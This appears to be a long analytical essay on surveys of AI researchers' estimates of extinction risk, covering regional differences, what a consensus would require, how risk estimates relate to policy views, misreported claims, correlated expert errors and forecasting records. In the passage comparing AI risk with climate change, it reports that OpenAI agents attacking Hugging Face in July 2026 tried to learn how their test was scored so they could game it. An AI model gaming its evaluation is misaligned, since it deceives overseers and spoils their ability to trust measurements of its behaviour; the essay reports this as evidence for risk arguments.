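In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave a median probability of 10% for extinction, compared with 5% for those with North American or European degrees. The groups' answers may differ less than the medians do, because 47% of everyone who answered the general question gave at least 10%. A group's median would be 10% if its share were only a few points higher.

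The same respondents seemed no gloomier in their other answers. As the table above shows, their median probability for extremely good outcomes was 15%, compared with 10% for the other regions, and they thought outcomes that were bad on balance were less likely. Their median for extremely bad outcomes was 5%, the same as everyone else's. They also expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest of the sample.

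Their earlier forecasts may help explain why they stood out on only one of the two questions. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist when they answered the question about long-run outcomes, but not when they answered the extinction question. Someone who is sure such machines are coming will tend to give a higher answer to the extinction question than someone who doubts it, even if both think the machines equally dangerous. AI Impacts did not test this explanation, and rounding could also have produced the pattern.

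Like "industry", "Asia" is a broad category. It includes China, India and Japan, and Grace and colleagues don't report extinction estimates by country. The region's median of 10% could reflect high estimates in one country and typical ones in several others.

Researchers also often work in a different country from the one where they took their first degree. A researcher who studied in Shanghai and has spent fifteen years in California counts as Asian in this comparison. In GovAI's survey, Zhang and colleagues had enough respondents with Chinese undergraduate degrees to report their average ratings, but too few who did research in China to include them in a comparison of trust in the two countries' armed forces. Most of the respondents with Chinese degrees therefore probably worked elsewhere.

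People who emigrate may differ from classmates who stayed, and they have different colleagues and read different news. The 10% median therefore shouldn't be reported as the opinion of researchers in Asia, especially not those in China.

### Rivalry and trust between the US and China

GovAI found a difference by country of study on one of its thirteen issues, competition between the US and China over AI. Respondents with Chinese undergraduate degrees rated its importance at an average of 2.26 on the scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.90 for those with US degrees and 1.59 for those with European degrees.

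The gap between the Chinese and US groups is not statistically significant. No issue had more than 179 ratings in all, so the national groups must have been small. The low European figure could mean that people outside China and the US felt less involved, but GovAI didn't ask for reasons.

All three groups rated the issue lower than the US public did. The public's average was 2.52, 0.62 points higher than that of researchers with US degrees. The gap between researchers with US degrees and those with Chinese degrees was smaller, at 0.36 points. On this issue, being an AI researcher seems to have mattered at least as much as nationality, though country of study is only a rough guide to nationality.

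Country of study made a clearer difference to whom researchers trusted to shape advanced AI. Researchers with US degrees trusted China's government and military, and the Chinese companies Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba, significantly less than researchers with Chinese degrees did. Researchers with Chinese degrees trusted both Chinese and Western technology companies more than those with US degrees did. They also distinguished less between the two groups of companies (p < 0.001).

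Two researchers could therefore agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about who should control it. For example, only one of them might think a large laboratory is more dangerous in Beijing than in San Francisco. Asking them for the probability of extinction would not reveal that disagreement. The answers are from 2019, before most of the current rivalry over advanced AI.

### Researchers who work in Asia

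UCL asked respondents where they worked, so its survey is a better source on country than those that recorded only degrees. Of the 3,765 people who named a country, 25% worked in the US, 11% in the UK and 8% (about 300 people) in China. Another 29% lived in the European Union. The NLP survey had only about ten respondents in China, or 3% of its sample. In all, 714 of UCL's respondents worked in low- and middle-income countries, about 430 of them in China or India.

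Groups of this size would be large enough for a useful comparison. With 300 respondents in China, the share naming any particular worry would have a margin of error of less than six percentage points. But O'Donovan and colleagues did not include country among the variables they tested against the main worries. They checked only whether UK researchers differed markedly from the others on any major issue, because they wanted to compare the sample with the British public, and they found no substantial differences.

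The survey was available only in English, and the team found respondents through English-language papers. A researcher in Hangzhou or Seoul who publishes in English may have closer ties to American and European colleagues than one who writes mainly in Chinese or Korean. If those ties affect opinions about risk, even a comparison by workplace would understate the differences in opinion between countries.

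Surveys run within a country can reach people whom an English invitation misses. Zeng and Sun's survey on strong AI in China is one source on views there. Its results need to be compared with those of AI Impacts question by question, because "strong AI" is not the same as "high-level machine intelligence", and asking whether people should build it is different from asking whether it will cause extinction.

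### Differences within groups

Michael and colleagues found more variation within demographic groups than between them. The same seems to hold for the AI Impacts extinction question. In 2023, the middle half of answers to the general version spanned 19 percentage points, almost four times the gap between the medians for researchers with Asian and North American degrees. Two researchers who both studied in Asia, or both work in industry, can easily differ by more than the averages of any two groups in these surveys.

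Even the strongest link in the NLP survey, between working in industry and rejecting the claim that private firms have too much influence, is little help in predicting one person's view. Since 74% of all respondents agreed with the claim, the best guess about any one of them is that they agreed. Knowing that a respondent worked in industry would not change that guess, because most people in industry agreed too.

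## What would count as a consensus

The claim that AI researchers agree about the danger can mean at least four things: most researchers think the chance of a catastrophe is too high to ignore, most think a catastrophe is likely, most worry about it more than anything else, or most want a particular policy. The same survey can support one of these claims and contradict another.

| Claim | What a survey would have to ask | Result needed |
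|---|---|---|
| Most researchers think the chance of catastrophe is not negligible | The probability of a defined catastrophe by a set date | More than half answer above a threshold fixed in advance |
| Most think it likely | The same | More than half answer above 50% |
| Most rank it first among their concerns | One choice from a list of comparable dangers | More than half choose catastrophe |
| Most want a particular policy | A choice between a named policy and its alternatives | More than half choose that policy |

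"Most" needs only a bare majority, while "consensus" usually means much wider agreement. A survey that found 51% on one side would justify writing "most researchers", but it would also show a divided field.

### Negligible, likely and most worrying

Whether a risk is negligible depends on the stakes. In a world of 8 billion people, a 1% chance of everyone dying amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which few people would ignore. A survey team has to choose its threshold for a non-negligible risk before it sees the answers, because afterwards it can nearly always find one that most respondents' estimates exceed.

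The team also has to count people who refuse to give a number. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a November 2026 poll in which the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI causes human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Some thought the risk low and the evidence very weak. Others said people know far too little to make an estimate. An average of the estimates would leave out this last group, even though theirs is a serious answer.

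For most researchers to think a catastrophe likely, the median estimate would have to be above 50%. In December 2024, 26% of the respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 25% chance, so no more than 26% can have given it at least 50%. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) found that in earlier waves, the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022.

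On average, the 2022 respondents gave a 50% probability to good outcomes, 18% to neutral ones and 31% to bad ones, including 14% for extremely bad ones. A reader who commented on the post said the "consensual prediction" among AI researchers was that their work is "fairly likely" to lead to an extinction-level catastrophe. Another correctly replied that the graphs showed no such consensus.

Rankings are harder to interpret than probabilities, because people don't always worry most about what they consider most severe. In the MIT study of 272 experts, overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth among the top concerns but only 20th of 24 by severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that people may be swayed by how prominent a risk is when it lies outside their own field, or may care about something that the severity scale doesn't capture. Rankings also depend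 on how many entries the list gives each kind of risk. If it has one entry for misuse and five for different ways of losing control, misuse may come first even if more people fear losing control.

### Why estimates of risk don't settle policy

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked respondents which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, assuming that "any change in speed affects all projects equally". This is close to a question about policy. Of the 675 people who answered, 4.8% chose much slower, 29.9% somewhat slower, 26.9% the current speed, 22.8% somewhat faster and 15.6% much faster.

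Portfolio reports that in December 2024, 34% preferred faster progress, 29% the current pace and 34% slower progress (these add up to 97%). The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%.

Respondents were evenly split on how fast AI should progress, although 51% gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Even if the 34% who wanted slower progress all belonged to that 51%, a third of the more worried group would still have preferred the current pace or a faster one.

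This may be because the case for slowing down depends on how much it would reduce the risk, and not only on how large the risk is. Fear of being overtaken by a rival is a less likely explanation, because in the question every project slows equally. One researcher might put the chance of extinction at 30% but think that slower progress would only delay it, while another puts the chance at 4% and thinks that extra time for safety research would halve it. The less worried researcher has the better reason to slow down, since it would lower the risk by two percentage points. People also disagree about how much harm a delay would do. Someone who expects AI to cure common diseases will expect each year of delay to mean more deaths from them.

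The Cybernews survey of October 2026 also shows a loose link between risk estimates and views on slowing AI development. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that just over four in ten of the 103 respondents gave an AI catastrophe this century at least a 10% chance. Yet almost 55% wanted to slow or pause development of the most advanced systems, and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace. Some of those who wanted to slow or pause must have put the risk below 10% or declined to estimate it.

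Neither survey asked about a specific policy. A pause that binds only American companies, a treaty with China and a licence for large training runs would all slow progress, and a researcher could support one and oppose the others.

### Three public claims and where they came from

In March 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the *New York Times* that half of the more than 700 researchers in a survey saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI. They were citing the 2022 AI Impacts survey, but the 10% was the median among only the 162 people who answered the loss-of-control version of the extinction question. The general version, which fits the essay's description better, had a median of 5%.

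With 162 people, the margin of error on "half" is about eight percentage points either way. The small number didn't necessarily bias the result, because AI Impacts assigns the versions at random.

The essay could have used a larger group. Grace's post, published the same month, reported that nearly half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes, but that question mentioned extinction only as an example. By December 2024, the essay's claim had become a fair description of AI Impacts' respondents, just over half of whom gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similar disempowerment.

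The title of Karanam's article about the UCL survey makes the opposite claim, that researchers are not concerned about the existential threat of AI ("Our survey suggests not"). UCL had asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The article words this as "What worries you most about AI?", so it is no longer obvious that people could name only one worry. The title also leaves out "most", and so is about whether researchers are concerned rather than what worries them most.

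The title's claim that researchers are not concerned would need support from a survey in which hardly any researchers say they are concerned when asked directly. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts asked in December 2024 about an AI that causes a catastrophe, 43% called it a substantial or extreme concern. Since 57% didn't, the title could defensibly have said that most researchers are not very concerned about this scenario, but not that researchers in general are unconcerned.

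NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports two 10% estimates for very different dangers. It quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans, potentially within a decade, at 10%. It also reports that more than 270 experts in the MIT study saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years, which NDTV explains could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A reader who remembers only the matching numbers could wrongly think the experts agreed with Hinton.

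The 10% is also hard to reconcile with the MIT study, whose experts gave an average chance of 21.5% that dangerous capabilities alone would lead to a catastrophe if nobody took extra precautions. The chance that at least one of the 24 risks would do so should be higher.

### The comparison with climate change

Climate science has the best-known measured consensus. In 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published a survey of 3,146 Earth scientists, of whom 82% said that human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Agreement was higher in the small group of climate specialists who mostly published on climate change, where 75 of 77 (97%) said the same.

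AI researchers who have thought more about AI risk give somewhat higher estimates of extinction risk, but specialists disagree widely. Their estimates in Rob Bensinger's survey ranged from about 2% to 98%. Their higher average may also reflect who chooses to enter the field.

Climatologists' conclusion about warming doesn't depend on their motives, although some of them surely also chose their subject because they were already worried about the planet. Anyone with the right equipment can measure how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation. The theory of greenhouse warming also predicts that the upper atmosphere will cool while the surface warms. Satellites and weather balloons have recorded this pattern, which a brighter sun would not cause.

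Nobody has a theory of AI-caused extinction that predicts measurements in this way, but some of the arguments have consequences that researchers can observe. SMARTmania reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored so that they could game it. Safety researchers had long warned that AI systems might pursue a score in ways their developers never intended, so the incident supports that part of the argument. But it provides little evidence about whether people would fail to stop a far more capable system, which the estimates of extinction also depend on.

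The comparison also tends to exaggerate what climate scientists agree on. The 97% figure refers to agreement that humans are causing warming. Scientists who accept this can still disagree about how much damage warming will do and whether governments should tax carbon. Surveys of AI researchers could ask similarly narrow questions, such as whether current training methods can reliably stop a model from deceiving its users. Agreement on this would not show that extinction is likely, but researchers could test the answer by experiment.

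### Why a thousand experts may count as ten

Agreement among many experts is strong evidence only if they could have been wrong in different ways. If they all read the same book and the book is wrong, asking more of them won't reveal the error.

Statisticians can calculate how much this matters. Suppose that n people estimate the same quantity, that their errors all have the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is then

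σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n.

For m people with independent errors it would be σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judgements that would be as informative as the whole group:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the errors of 1,000 people have a correlation of only 0.1, their average estimate is about as accurate as the average of 10 independent estimates (m = 1,000 ÷ 100.9). If individuals are typically wrong by 20 percentage points, the average would typically be wrong by 6.4 points, compared with 0.6 points if all 1,000 estimates were independent.

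Surveying more people from the same background adds little. However large the group becomes, its weight cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which here is 10, and another 1,000 members would raise it only from 9.91 to 9.96. Ten people from a different background would add about five, if their errors are unrelated to the first group's and have a correlation of 0.1 with one another.

This partly supports a complaint by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, who told Scientific American that the 2023 AI Impacts survey left out FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI. Researchers who publish there might be as wrong about the risk of extinction as machine learning researchers, but perhaps for different reasons.

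The correlation of 0.1 is only an example. Measuring the real correlation would require knowing the right answer, which can't be worked out from the spread of opinions. If a shared mistake made every researcher's estimate ten points too high, the estimates would still differ from one another just as much.

Readers can still look for shared sources. The most pessimistic answers in the Svenska Dagbladet poll, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. If they formed their views by talking to one another, their answers should count as fewer than three independent opinions, but Omni doesn't report whether they did.

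Shared experience can also make researchers too calm about AI risk. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces academics' dislike of speculation to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for promising more than it could deliver. Researchers afterwards preferred rigorous results to predictions, and a generation of them may have learned to distrust dramatic forecasts, including any that were correct.

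Warnings from AI company leaders, one possible shared source of researchers' estimates, seem to have had little effect. In mid-2023, the heads of several AI companies signed a widely reported statement on the risk of extinction. If researchers had simply copied such warnings, their estimates should have risen between the 2022 and 2023 waves of the AI Impacts survey, but they hardly changed. Older sources that both groups of respondents had read, such as books and science fiction, may still have influenced them.

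### Does building AI make someone an expert on its risks?

Someone who trains AI models knows a lot about what those models can do and how they fail. Whether AI destroys humanity also depends on how armies would use it, whether governments would notice the danger in time, and how hard it is to build a biological weapon. A machine learning researcher may know no more about these questions than any other educated person.

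Forecasts of AI progress are closer to researchers' own work and easier to check. In the AI Impacts surveys, the date by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of existing has moved earlier with each new wave, from 2061 in the 2016 wave to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. If forecasters make full use of what they know, new information should push their dates later about as often as earlier. Three moves in the same direction suggest that the earlier forecasts put the date too late, although each wave asked different people and nobody can yet say which date is right.

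Other experts had expected faster progress from the start. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a median forecast of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Ten years after Müller and Bostrom published a short version of the survey in 2014, the AI Impacts respondents gave a date within the 2040 to 2050 range.

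Forecasts about the next few months are a better test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), experts predicted the longest tasks any model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, so the forecast implies a doubling about every seven months. Superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours.

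The groups disagreed more about when a model would manage eight-hour tasks. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. Also in 2026, FRI concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

FRI also corrected how it presented a forecast from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) after criticism from a writer called titotal, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. FRI had asked the experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. The average answer was 23%, which FRI first reported as if it were the probability of rapid progress. But an expert could answer 23% either because they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario or because they thought there was a 23%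 chance that everyone would.

Company leaders, by contrast, have tended to predict faster progress than has occurred. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* cites Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. In October 2026, only 22.3% of Cybernews's respondents thought even AGI existed. Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, so his deadline has not yet passed. Ordinary researchers have probably underestimated the pace of progress, while Musk overestimated it, so it is hard to name one group whose forecasts deserve trust on every question.

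A researcher who underestimates AI progress doesn't necessarily underestimate its danger. If powerful systems arrive earlier than expected, people have less time to make them safe, which should raise the estimate of risk. But the researcher may also have underestimated how quickly safety methods would improve. And the general extinction question has no deadline, so expecting powerful AI sooner doesn't have to change someone's answer.

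The 2023 AI Impacts survey will soon allow a more direct test. Respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of reaching several milestones by 2028, such as building a payment processing site from scratch or writing a song that listeners can't tell from a new one by a popular musician. After that date, Grace and colleagues could compare the extinction estimates of respondents who forecast the milestones well with those of respondents who forecast them badly.
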